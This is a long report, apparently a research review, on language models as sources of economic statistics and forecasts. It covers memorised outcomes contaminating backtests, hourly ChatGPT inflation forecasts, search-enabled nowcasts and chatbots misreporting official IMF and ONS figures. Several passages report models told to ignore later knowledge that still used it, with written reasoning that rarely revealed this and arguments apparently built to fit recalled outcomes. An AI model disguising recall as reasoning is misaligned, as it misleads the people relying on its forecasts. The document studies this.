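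| GDP growth, first release | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Ten-year US government bond yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| Meta's share price, end of month | 0.37% | 29.60% |

The model recalled some data exactly. Its average error for the monthly change in US employment from October 2014 to September 2023 rounded to 0.00%. The model also dated sets of about nine front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*. For headlines from before the cutoff, it named the right year 98.5% of the time and the exact day 47.0% of the time. For headlines from after the cutoff, these shares fell to 28.8% and 7.9%.

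Recall was weaker for small companies. In the decade before the cutoff, the average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest. Recall was also poor for some famous shares with long histories, such as Apple (36.4%) and Microsoft (26.6%), which the researchers attribute to the thinning out of older data. Stock splits may explain part of it. When a company splits its shares, data providers usually divide all its earlier prices by the same factor, so one trading day can have several published prices. If the researchers used prices as originally traded, a model that recalled adjusted prices would give answers that were far too low, and the errors for Apple and Microsoft were skewed heavily toward underestimates.

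When the researchers asked GPT-4o about the months after its training cutoff, they falsely told it that its training data ran to the end of 2025. It declined to answer 62 of 354 questions about the S&P 500. Its other answers were on average 16.8% too low, in a period when the index rose strongly. Its figures for euro-area inflation were on average 2.03 percentage points too high, which suggests that it was extending the high inflation of 2022 and 2023 into later months. A policymaker who relied on these figures would have thought inflation was still a problem when it had largely subsided.

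GPT-4o also rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For the four rates in the table, the correlation between confidence and the size of the error before the cutoff ranged from −0.40 to 0.09. A useful confidence rating would have a strongly negative correlation, so these ratings were little help in spotting the bad figures.

### Why the two studies disagree about accuracy

The studies differ most on GDP. Claude Sonnet 3.5's root mean squared error for first releases was 1.36 points in the 1990s, 1.09 in the 2000s and 0.55 in the 2010s. GPT-4o's average absolute error since 1990 was 0.15 points. For normally distributed errors, root mean squared error is only about 25% larger than average absolute error, which is too little to explain the gap.

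Different definitions of GDP growth probably aren't the reason. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe their series as year-over-year growth, which is smoother and easier to recall, but its actual values have a standard deviation of 4.48 points. That looks much more like the annualised quarterly growth that Crane and colleagues used. The number of repetitions can't explain it either, because averaging ten answers should have made Claude's errors smaller.

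Differences between the models explain some of the gap. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose average error on GDP growth was 0.48 points, about three times that of GPT-4o. The prompts may matter as much. GPT-4o was told to answer to the best of its recollection and returned only a number and a confidence rating, whereas Claude's prompt required it to reason before answering. In a sample answer published by Crane and colleagues, Claude considered demobilisation and pent-up consumer demand after the Second World War and gave growth of −3.5% for the last quarter of 1945. This is closer to an estimate than to recall, and such reasoning could replace a number the model had stored. Crane and colleagues also suggest that the difference is specific to the models or the prompts. Running both prompts on both models would show how much each contributes.

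### Telling a model to ignore what came later

Economists often want to know how well a model would have forecast past events, so they tell it to use only information from before a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether this works. When they told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2015, it correctly gave the direction of the S&P 500's daily move on 98.1% of later days. Nobody can predict daily moves that well, so the model must have used what it had memorised.

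The results of their test on GDP growth are less clear. They first put a false knowledge cutoff of December 2010 in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. GPT-4o correctly stated whether growth was above 2.5% for 98.0% of the quarters after that date. For quarters after its real cutoff, the figure was 40%, based on at most six quarters. But the question asked for the earliest published estimate of growth, so the false cutoff was the only sign that the model should hold anything back. When the user's message also restricted it to knowledge from before 2011, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and got 69% of the rest right. The instruction clearly changed its behaviour, but the later data may still have influenced the answers it gave.

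Another common safeguard is masking. The researchers took the opening statements from companies' calls with investors and replaced names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. From a text about order backlogs and delayed shipments, it identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018. It identified 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones.

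Masking hid dates better than company names. GPT-4o identified the right quarter for 93% of Apple's earnings calls but only 1.4% of Microsoft's, and without the date it is harder to recall what the share price did next. GPT-4o could infer even less from single masked headlines. For the largest companies, it named the right one 7.5% of the time, barely better than the 7.0% it would have got by always naming the company with the most headlines. However, short and vague text also gives a forecaster little to work with. A report of weak smartphone demand in China is specific enough to help with a forecast, but that detail also points to Apple.

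### Why contaminated backtests are uninformative

A backtest applies an investment strategy to past data to see what it would have earned. For a strategy based on a language model, this could mean supplying the news from a day in 2015, asking which shares to buy, and checking the prices afterwards. The news is old, but the model's weights also contain information from later years. Suppose that the model recalls the outcome in a share m of cases and always uses it, and that its forecasts are right with probability s in the rest. Its accuracy is then

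accuracy = m + (1 − m) · s

A model could score 80% in a backtest by recalling nothing and forecasting with 80% accuracy, or by recalling 60% of outcomes and guessing the others by tossing a coin, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The backtest does not reveal the model's forecasting accuracy, which is all that matters for future profits because the model cannot recall what has not happened yet. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They add that poor results are no more informative, because a model might know the outcome and still produce a plausible mistake.

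A model's explanation doesn't resolve this either. Eliseev and Seleznev, of the Bank of Russia, gave Kimi-K2 some economic statistics for May 2005 and told it to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead, using no other knowledge from after May 2002. Its explanation drew on the rate rises of the 1990s and arrived at 5.0%, the actual rate in May 2006. The model may have reasoned well, or it may have recalled the rate and built an argument to fit.

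Eliseev and Seleznev tested for such recall by giving the models the same statistics and instructions again but changing the date of the forecast to 2030. If a model did not use its later knowledge, it should produce the same range of forecasts for both dates. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed this test across 80 starting dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of the prompt. Failure is a strong reason to suspect recall but does not prove it, because the year 2030 itself might also change a model's forecasts.

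*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes a more direct check. In its example, a model is given only the name Kodak and the date 29 July 2020, when a surge in the company's share price was widely reported. The model put the probability that the price had risen at about 0.9999. Any backtest that included that day would have counted this as a successful forecast.

The size of the distortion varies between models. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before the test period with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the average return of one model's strategy from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), an increase of about a sixth. Another family of models, ChronoGPT, showed no such gain. The effect could be larger in commercial models, which have probably memorised more.

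### Evidence from models of 2026

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), the nearest equivalent to these recall tests on 2026 models, tested trading agents built on models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent was given every event twice, once with the company's name and dates and once without them. The largest gain in the study came around earnings announcements, from a model that was given the company's name and whose training data probably included the outcome. A separate probe found that GPT-5.6 Luna had memorised outcomes even where its agent did not use them.

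The results after bad news were less clear. Names helped some agents choose which fallen shares to buy, but the advantage did not match the models' cutoffs. The agents' warnings of a further fall gave better evidence of memory. The study scored these warnings by how often an agent ranked a share that later fell as more likely to fall than one that did not, where 50% is chance. No agent scored above 58% without names, but the Gemini agent scored 73% on the heavily reported 2020 crash when it was given names.

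Forecasts made before an outcome exists avoid the problem, as in a project that collected hourly inflation forecasts from ChatGPT. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also collected forecasts in advance, for sixteen American indicators over six months. GPT-5 with web search matched the consensus of professional economists on the study's overall score. Models may well have real forecasting skill, then, but establishing it this way takes time. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 190 independent outcomes to distinguish a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss. Daily share prices supply that many in under a year, but quarterly GDP would take nearly half a century, and the developer will have withdrawn the model long before then.

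## Hourly inflation forecasts from ChatGPT, 2024 to 2025

A forecast of next month's inflation starts from today's rate, so it also shows how up to date the forecaster is. In *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts in real time from GPT-4 Turbo, a version of ChatGPT. From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, their software sent the model, which had no internet access, the same request every hour. The request gave the current date and time and asked for US consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve. It also told the model to use no information from after that time and to name its sources.

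GPT-4 Turbo was the latest model available when the researchers set up the project in April 2024. OpenAI had announced it in November 2023 with a knowledge cutoff of April 2023, although the company's documentation later gave December 2023. The researchers used the April date, which means the model's knowledge was about a year old when the project was set up and more than two years old by the end.

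### Out-of-sample and retrospective forecasts

The hourly forecasts are out-of-sample, meaning the model made them before the outcome existed. Most earlier studies used retrospective forecasts, in which a model is told to ignore later information and "predict" a past month. A 2024 study by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici did this with Google's PaLM and found that the model's inflation forecasts compared well with those of professionals. The Czech National Bank (CNB) built on their method when it first tried language models for medium-term inflation forecasts, using OpenAI's o1 and Grok 2.

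Economists have long tested conventional statistical models on past data. They estimate a model on data up to, say, March 2015, forecast April, add the April figure and repeat, so no forecast uses later data. A language model, however, has already been trained on the later data.

To compare the two methods, Alam and colleagues also made retrospective forecasts. In October 2025 they sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request with every date from 1 January 2019 to 30 April 2024. For dates before April 2023, the model could have reproduced the outcome from its training data, at least for the current month. For later dates, the outcome was public but probably missing from that data.

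### Errors before and after the cutoff

The main comparison uses nowcasts, which are estimates of the current month's inflation made before the official figure comes out. The benchmark is the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily nowcast. The researchers averaged each forecaster's nowcasts within a month and calculated the mean squared error. They also counted directional errors, which are months when the nowcast rose while inflation fell, or the reverse.

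| | Retrospective, before the cutoff (Jan 2019 to Apr 2023) | Retrospective, after the cutoff (May 2023 to Apr 2024) | Out-of-sample (May 2024 to Jun 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, mean squared error | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Cleveland Fed, mean squared error | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| ChatGPT's error ÷ Cleveland Fed's | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| ChatGPT, wrong direction | 24.0% | 66.7% | 53.8% |
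| Cleveland Fed, wrong direction | 18.0% | 8.3% | 15.4% |

ChatGPT's raw error was much smaller in the out-of-sample period than before the cutoff, but inflation was also far more stable than it had been between 2019 and 2023, which made it easier to forecast. The Cleveland Fed's error fell to about a ninth of its earlier level, while ChatGPT's fell only to a little over a third. Dividing ChatGPT's error by the Cleveland Fed's removes the part of the change that both forecasters shared. For the out-of-sample period, the ratio is 0.080 ÷ 0.011, or about 7.3.

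Taking square roots converts these errors to percentage points. In the out-of-sample period, ChatGPT typically missed by about 0.28 points and the Cleveland Fed by about 0.10. A miss of 0.28 points may not matter to somebody who only wants to know whether inflation is high or low, but it matters more to somebody who needs to know where inflation is heading. The percentages in the table mean that ChatGPT predicted the wrong direction 7 times out of 13, about as often as a coin toss would, and the Cleveland Fed did so 2 times out of 13.

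The periods after the cutoff cover only 12 and 14 months, and the Cleveland Fed's errors in them are so small that a slight change in those errors would move the ratio a lot. The difference between 12.8 and 7.3 therefore means little. ChatGPT also had no current data, while the Cleveland Fed's nowcast uses daily oil prices and weekly gasoline prices, so the ratio reflects missing data as well as any lack of forecasting skill.

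The two retrospective periods provide the cleanest evidence that the cutoff matters. The researchers used the same model and prompt for both, within two days of each other. ChatGPT's forecasts were still much less accurate for dates after April 2023, while the Cleveland Fed's were more accurate.

### Forecasts that start from the same level every month

GPT-4 Turbo received a new date every hour but no new data, so it kept forecasting much the same inflation path for the coming year. Its first forecast, in May 2024, was 2.9% for that month, 3.1% for July and 2.3% for May 2025. When Alam and colleagues plotted the model's out-of-sample forecasts at four-month intervals, the lines all started at around the same level and ran largely parallel. An up-to-date forecaster would start each new forecast from the latest inflation figure.

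The retrospective forecasts from before the cutoff changed with events. When inflation was below average in 2020, the model predicted a rise, and from 2021 it predicted a fall. The later forecasts were rigid, but someone who saw only one could have taken it for a sensible view that inflation would stay close to its trend. They would have had no reason to suspect that the model would give nearly the same forecast half a year later.

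The prompt may have contributed to the constant starting level. The researchers had included the line "Jan2024: 3.2%" to show the format they wanted, and they could not rule out that the model treated it as data. For the retrospective forecasts, they replaced it with a figure for December 2018. Restoring the original line in those forecasts did not materially change their accuracy, but for most of those dates the model could draw on information from its training. In 2025, the example may have been one of the most recent inflation figures it had.

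### An 8.6% forecast for May 2022

Good retrospective forecasts from before the cutoff could reflect skill or recall, but one set of answers suggests recall. When the researchers dated the request May 2021 and asked for inflation a year later, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, close to the actual May 2022 rate of 8.53%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, so a forecaster in May 2021 would have had little reason to choose such a high number.

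The researchers call this potential leakage because they cannot observe where the number came from, but it is hard to explain any other way. Averaging could easily have hidden it. Suppose the other 82.5% of answers had averaged 2.5%. The overall average would then have been about 3.6% (0.175 × 8.6 + 0.825 × 2.5), which looks like a genuine forecast that inflation was about to rise.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the renamed paper with the Kodak example, found a similar boundary in company data. They estimated how likely a model was to have learned the outcome for a given company and date in training. This likelihood was well above zero throughout the training period and fell to almost zero right after the cutoff. The model also predicted share returns better where the likelihood was high, as one would expect if recall was improving its forecasts.

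### How much an instruction to forget achieves

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how much of this advantage an instruction can remove. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 questions had been resolved before every model's cutoff and 276 after all of them. The models answered with a probability p, which the researchers scored with the Brier score:

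Brier score = (p − y)²

y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Without any instruction, the models did much better on the older questions, whose outcomes they could have learned in training. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap between older and newer questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars so heavily.

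Models trained to reason at length before answering had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.086 against 0.064. Their written reasoning rarely showed it, since 98.8% of the step-by-step explanations the researchers requested from these models contained no reference to anything after the permitted date.

A comparison of only one pair of models suggests that the gap was not mainly due to the newer questions being harder. Li and colleagues compared the two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached the end of that year, scored 0.136, better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, which had a cutoff of September 2024. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead.

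### Fake date tests

The fake date tests by Eliseev and Seleznev compare forecasts made from the same statistics under a real past date and a date in 2030. Unlike the method used by Li and colleagues, they don't need questions from after the cutoff as a comparison. For a forecast dated May 2005, the stricter of the two versions forbids the model to use any knowledge from after May 2002, apart from the statistics in the prompt. The looser version allows all knowledge up to May 2005.

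The three-year gap addresses what the researchers call context bias. A model's training data includes a great deal about the economic debates and policy decisions of 2005, but nothing comparable for a date after its training. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly could therefore forecast better from 2005 than from today. GPT-4 Turbo lacked this background in 2025. The stricter test removes most of this bias from the comparison, so a difference between the two dates suggests that the model used information about the outcome.

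The models forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate, inflation and GDP growth a year ahead. For each past date, Eliseev and Seleznev measured the largest distance between the 100 forecasts with the real date and the 100 with the fake one:

D = max |F_real(x) − F_fake(x)|

F(x) is the share of forecasts at or below x. If 90% of the forecasts with the real date are at or below 2% but only 40% of those with the fake date are, D is at least 0.5. To test whether chance could explain D, the researchers pooled the 200 forecasts, split them at random into two groups 10,000 times and counted how often D was at least as large as in the original split. With 80 dates, one could easily produce a large D by chance, so they multiplied the smallest probability by 80.

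Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 failed the stricter test for all three variables, with a corrected probability of at most 0.008. They also failed the looser test. The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

The forecasts from November 2008 show how hard it is to spot such recall by reading. The prompt gave growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. The models mostly interpreted these numbers as the start of a recession when given the real date, but emphasized the risk of inflation more when the date was changed to 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its recession forecast without mentioning any real event, and the researchers write that its explanation alone would rarely arouse suspicion. Qwen3's recall was easier to spot in the looser test. Its forecast dated 15 August 2008 mentioned a sharp fall in commodity prices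 over the second half of the year, which had barely begun.

To check whether the year 2030 had changed the forecasts, the researchers let the models use knowledge up to August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates, with a few exceptions. For example, Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month in the prompt, but Qwen3 still failed when the researchers matched the months. Recall therefore most likely explains most of the failures, although the result applies to one prompt and three models that do not reason at length.

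### Named sources and search results

In its first answer, GPT-4 Turbo listed the sources for its hourly forecasts as inflation data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports from the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and analysis by major financial institutions. The model had no internet access, so it could not have consulted any of them when it answered. Alam and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sources it named and the numbers it gave. When they told it to leave out the forecasts of various agencies in the retrospective exercise, the results became only slightly worse. The listed sources therefore did not help in judging how current a forecast was.

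The researchers also tried retrieval augmentation by searching Bing with their prompt and giving the model the top ten results. The forecasts then varied more from month to month but did not reliably become more accurate. The paper gives no figures for this trial. A long forecasting prompt makes a poor search query, so a model that chooses its own searches might do better.

### Newer models that search for themselves

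Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on US data releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. Each model estimated sixteen indicators and decided what to search for every hour, from the last week of the month being measured until the official release. The benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast from Bloomberg's survey of economists.

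The overall score gives more weight to indicators that move the stock market. For each release, the researchers took the difference between the model's last estimate and the consensus and converted it into a predicted share price movement, using the market's reactions to surprises since 2010. They compared this with the actual movement from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after it. The consensus predicts no surprise and therefore no movement. With E as the sum of squared errors in these predictions, the score is

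score = (E_consensus − E_model) / (E_consensus + E_model)

A score of zero means a tie with the consensus, and a positive score means beating it. The table also shows the models' estimates of March 2026 inflation, which the government put at 3.3% on 10 April.

| Model | Overall score | Median inflation estimate, 2 to 7 April | Last estimate before the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 2.50% | 3.30% |
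| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 3.10% | 3.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 2.65% | 3.42% |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 2.65% | 2.70% |

GPT-5's squared error was about 0.8% smaller than the consensus's, a difference that is not statistically significant. Qwen3-80B's was about 28% larger than the consensus's, no better than a simple statistical model that extrapolates each series from its own past.

The models were probably less accurate, relative to the economists, than these scores suggest. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the release, which adds noise to both the models' and the economists' errors and pulls the score towards zero. In a follow-up in July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues also scored the forecasts against the economic surprises themselves. GPT-5's score fell from −0.118 to −0.267 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from −0.080 to −0.404. By this measure, their squared errors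 were about 1.7 and 2.4 times that of the consensus.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the follow-up when one copy of the model researched the figures, another checked them independently and a third reconciled the results. This setup scored +0.020 against share prices and +0.019 against the surprises. It did better partly because it stayed closer to the consensus: its predicted surprises were about a quarter the size of the single model's. Each run took about fifteen minutes. The comparison covers only one month of releases.

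Inflation accounted for about half of the four models' average shortfall in the main evaluation. The researchers also simulated hourly bets on inflation in February and March 2026, using prices from Polymarket, a prediction market. Bets based on the Cleveland Fed's nowcast earned 91.5% on the money staked, while those based on GPT-5 lost 40.2% and those based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 72.0%.

An energy shock pushed inflation up from 2.4% in February to 3.3% in March, but three of the four models gave estimates much closer to the February figure throughout the first week of April. GPT-5 raised its estimate on 8 April, when a report showed shrinking gasoline stocks and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. Its last estimate was exactly right. But a user who had asked a few days earlier would typically have received an answer 0.8 percentage points too low, even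 though the model had full access to the web.

Search did not always correct a model's estimate, even when the official figure had already been published. Qwen3-235B kept its estimate of the unemployment rate at 3.9% for two months while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. Zhao and colleagues argue that failed retrieval is unlikely to be the main cause of errors, because estimates moved to the official figure within a day of its release, but they report this check only for GPT-5. They did not record the models' searches, so Qwen3-235B may never have looked up the latest unemployment rate, or it may have found the rate and kept its old estimate.

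## Asking chatbots for official growth figures: the IMF test

The models in the hourly experiments had to estimate figures that no agency had published yet. Looking up a published figure should be easier, because the right answer already exists. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested this with its *World Economic Outlook*, a report published every April and October with growth figures and forecasts for most of the world. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *StatGPT* that general chatbots handle text well but often give official statistics that look reasonable and are wrong.

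### Twenty-five requests for the same table

The researchers asked for a table of growth rates in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, for 2018 to 2025, and named the latest *World Economic Outlook* as the source. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the prompt and the results for ChatGPT. The third column below is based on the 56 figures in a complete table (seven countries times eight years).

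| Setting | Requests | Figures requested | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one conversation | 10 | 560 | 34% |
| Each in a new conversation | 10 | 560 | 17% |
| All in one conversation, with the report supplied | 5 | 280 | 14% |

The percentages probably count individual figures, because scoring whole tables would give only multiples of 10% for ten requests and multiples of 20% for five. A near miss seems to have counted as an error. In *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025), the IMF's chief statistician writes that leading models fail at this same task and that most of their numbers are close but incorrect. With a score of 17%, some of the other 83% of figures may therefore still be useful. Someone who only wants to know whether Italy grew slowly could manage with a figure that is off by 0.2 points.

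Some of the wrong figures may also come from earlier editions of the IMF's data, because the IMF revises its forecasts and often its figures for past years. Checking the wrong answers against older editions would separate the outdated figures from the fabricated ones.

The sample is effectively smaller than the number of figures, because a chatbot can see the tables it has already produced in a conversation and may repeat them, including their mistakes. The 34% and 14% scores each come from a single conversation, so one lucky or unlucky first answer could account for much of the difference between them. The ten separate conversations, where the score was 17%, are better evidence of what a new user would get.

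Even treating every figure as an independent trial, the gap between 17% and 14% is too small to mean much. The standard error of a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ figures, is

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 560 and 280 figures, this is 2.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the three-point gap. Accuracy was low in all three settings, but the test can't show that supplying the report reduced it.

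It is still surprising that the report did not push the score close to 100%. The format may be one reason. Software usually converts a PDF to plain text before a model reads it, and a wide table can lose its alignment in the process, so the figure for 2021 ends up under 2022. With a long report, many systems also give the model only the passages that seem most relevant to the question. If the right table is missing, the model may fill the gaps from memory. Writing about the IMF paper in Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable note that spreadsheets and static tables, which suit human readers, make it harder for AI systems to retrieve the official values.

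Kroese described the problem in December 2025, so the tests are probably at least a year old. Newer models may well read tables better, so the scores are a poor guide to how ChatGPT would answer the same request today.

### Why a near miss is worse than an absurd number

Kroese writes that a figure that is close but wrong is arguably more dangerous than a wildly wrong one, because it is harder to detect and more likely to mislead. An analyst who reads that Canada's economy grew by 13% will look for the mistake, but will probably accept 1.0% without checking.

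The growth rates for 2024 in Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, a slide presentation, show how little it takes to change a conclusion:

| | United States | Canada | France | United Kingdom | Italy | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth, 2024 | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

If a chatbot gave Canada's growth as 1.0%, an error of 0.3 points, Canada would fall from second place to fourth. Apart from the United States, no country is more than 0.4 points from its nearest neighbour in the ranking. France and the United Kingdom are level, so an error of 0.1 points in either figure would make one appear to have outgrown the other. A minister could use the wrong figure to defend a budget, and it would look plausible.

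Comparisons are also less reliable than single figures because both numbers have to be right. At 17% accuracy, the chance that both are right is about 3% (0.17²) if errors are independent. If correct figures tend to occur together, because the model either found the right table or didn't, the chance could be as high as 17%.

Chatbots carry warnings about mistakes, but the "biggest fear" in Tebrake's slides is that people will ignore them because the tools are so easy to use and the results look plausible. Statistical offices publish a figure with its reference period, method and revision notes, which help readers check it. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that an AI summary can omit these details. A reader who sees only "1.1%" cannot tell whether it is a forecast from last April or a final estimate.

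### British growth in 1973

A smaller British trial shows more about where such errors come from, because it compared many tools and recorded their sources. Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, two data scientists, describe it in the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025). On 4 and 5 June 2025 they asked chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose an old year because they assumed only a few specialist sites would have the data. They compared the answers with the current series from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

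| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot, second attempt | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google's search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
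| DeepSeek, online | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Duck.ai (GPT-4o mini) | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3.1, offline, first run | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |

Only Gemini was right at the first attempt. Claude and DuckDuckGo's search assistant gave no figures. Claude's first source, however, was more useful than most of the numbers in the table, because it was the correct ONS page. The page was set to annual data, but a user who followed the link could have reached the answer in one click.

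ChatGPT's answer was outdated. It cited an ONS page whose data ended in 2018. At some time between 2018 and 2025, the ONS revised the figures for the first two quarters by 0.1 points each. The current page has the revised figures, but the ONS left the old page online at almost the same address. Temporal drift therefore affected even a growth rate from 1973, because the official answer changed more than forty years later. When the researchers repeated the question on another day, ChatGPT declined to answer and explained how to do the calculation instead.

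Google's search summary seems to have answered a different question. Multiplying the four ONS quarters together gives growth over the whole year to the end of 1973:

1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037

That is 3.7%, one of the summary's two values for the fourth quarter. For at least that value, the summary probably gave growth compared with the same quarter of the previous year. The right ONS page was at the top of the ordinary search results below the summary.

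In an interview for Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis attributed the errors mainly to search algorithms that selected old web pages. That explanation fits ChatGPT's errors well. The researchers suspected the same cause in Copilot's first attempt, but this is less convincing because all four quarters were wrong and the two ONS pages differ in only two. Copilot could have used another version, since the House of Lords site also had different figures. DeepSeek and Duck.ai cited no sources, so their numbers cannot be traced to a page.

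Old pages cannot explain the errors of models that ran offline, without search. Llama 3.1 gave four different sets of figures in four runs, with first-quarter growth ranging from −1.5% to 0.5%, even though its earlier answers were still in the conversation. A small version of DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, which suggests how plausible numbers can arise without data. Its reasoning started from growth of about 5% to 6% in 1973 and an oil crisis, and then tried out quarterly figures that would fit. Its final answer was 4%, 3%, 5% and −2%, labelled as hypothetical, but that label is easily lost when somebody copies the numbers into a spreadsheet.

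The trial covers one question and only a few runs per tool, so it can't rank the products. The products were also changing during the research. When Nellis and Furness checked again in September 2025, Google's chatbot and its search summary gave consistent results.

### Turning the question into a database query

The IMF's remedy is StatGPT, a system in which the language model never has to supply a statistic. It works in four steps:

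1. A user asks for data in ordinary words, for example Canada's economic growth since 2018.
2. The language model translates this into a structured query, which specifies a dataset, a country, an indicator, a frequency and a period.
3. The software sends the query to the database of a statistical agency through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another.
4. The database returns the published figures.

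The queries use SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistics that dates from the early 2000s. Because agencies label their data in the same way, one system can query many of them. Requesting a particular cell by its labels avoids both likely problems with the PDF, since no model has to find the right table or work out which column a number belongs to.

Tebrake and colleagues say that users receive the exact published figures every time. The design guarantees this if the figures go straight from the database to the screen. But according to the Market Research Society, the data first goes to a language model, which writes the answer. A model can copy a few numbers from a short, clean table much more easily than it can recall them, but it can still make a mistake, so a carefully designed system would show the original table beside the text.

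The software company EPAM (2024), which developed StatGPT with the IMF, first presented it in October 2023. In November 2024 it released version 2.0 for testing by the organisations behind SDMX and selected national statistical offices. The IMF paper acknowledges feedback from such testers. Nellis and Furness, who had seen only demonstrations, thought the approach sound in principle but wanted to test it. An obvious test would be to give StatGPT the same 25 requests and score its answers in the same way.

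General assistants such as Claude and Gemini can already get similar access through cyanheads' *imf-mcp-server*, which connects them to the IMF's databases. The assistant lists the available databases, then requests data from one using its identifier. The list omits old editions, such as the October 2025 *World Economic Outlook*, unless the assistant asks for them. That is a sensible default for current figures, but a user who needs an earlier edition has to say so.

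### An exact figure for the wrong question

A database query can't be more precise than the request behind it. *StatGPT*, a presentation for the IMF (Hurree Gobin, 2024), gives the example of a user who wants "some indicators of economic growth and inflation" for the United States. For inflation alone, the possible answers include two versions of the consumer price index, a price index for personal consumption and two measures of prices across the whole economy. More than a dozen providers offer the data, and some redistribute figures from others, so a user may not know which vintage they are looking at.

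If the request says only "inflation", the system has to choose an indicator. Data Stewards point out that when data are poorly described, a system may pick whichever indicator is most readily available, or return the wrong unit or period. The result would still be a real official figure, and an analyst who checked it against the database would find a match, so this error could be even harder to notice than an invented number.

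Public debt shows how large the difference can be. In an example on Tebrake's slides, a prompt produced a debt ratio of 117.1% of GDP. This matched neither figure in the October 2024 *World Economic Outlook*, which gave 123.256% for gross debt and 97.594% for net debt (gross debt minus the government's financial assets). A database query would not have returned 117.1%, but it could have returned either official figure, and the two are almost 26 percentage points apart. A user assessing whether a government can afford to borrow more has to know which measure to use.

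According to Conversable Economist, the IMF paper suggests that people who use ordinary chatbots narrow their requests in stages. The user starts with the general subject, then chooses a dataset, and only then asks for particular figures. This lets the user see which indicator has been chosen before getting any numbers. It also takes longer, and Nellis wondered why anyone who needs several rounds of questions wouldn't look up the data directly.

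In mid-2025 StatGPT also had no connection to Nomis or the UK Data Service, two British services that offer data in the SDMX format, so it could not have used either to answer the 1973 question. Tebrake and colleagues want agencies to open more of their databases to such queries and to describe the contents better. In the longer term, they propose a shared index of official statistics from around the world that AI systems could search.

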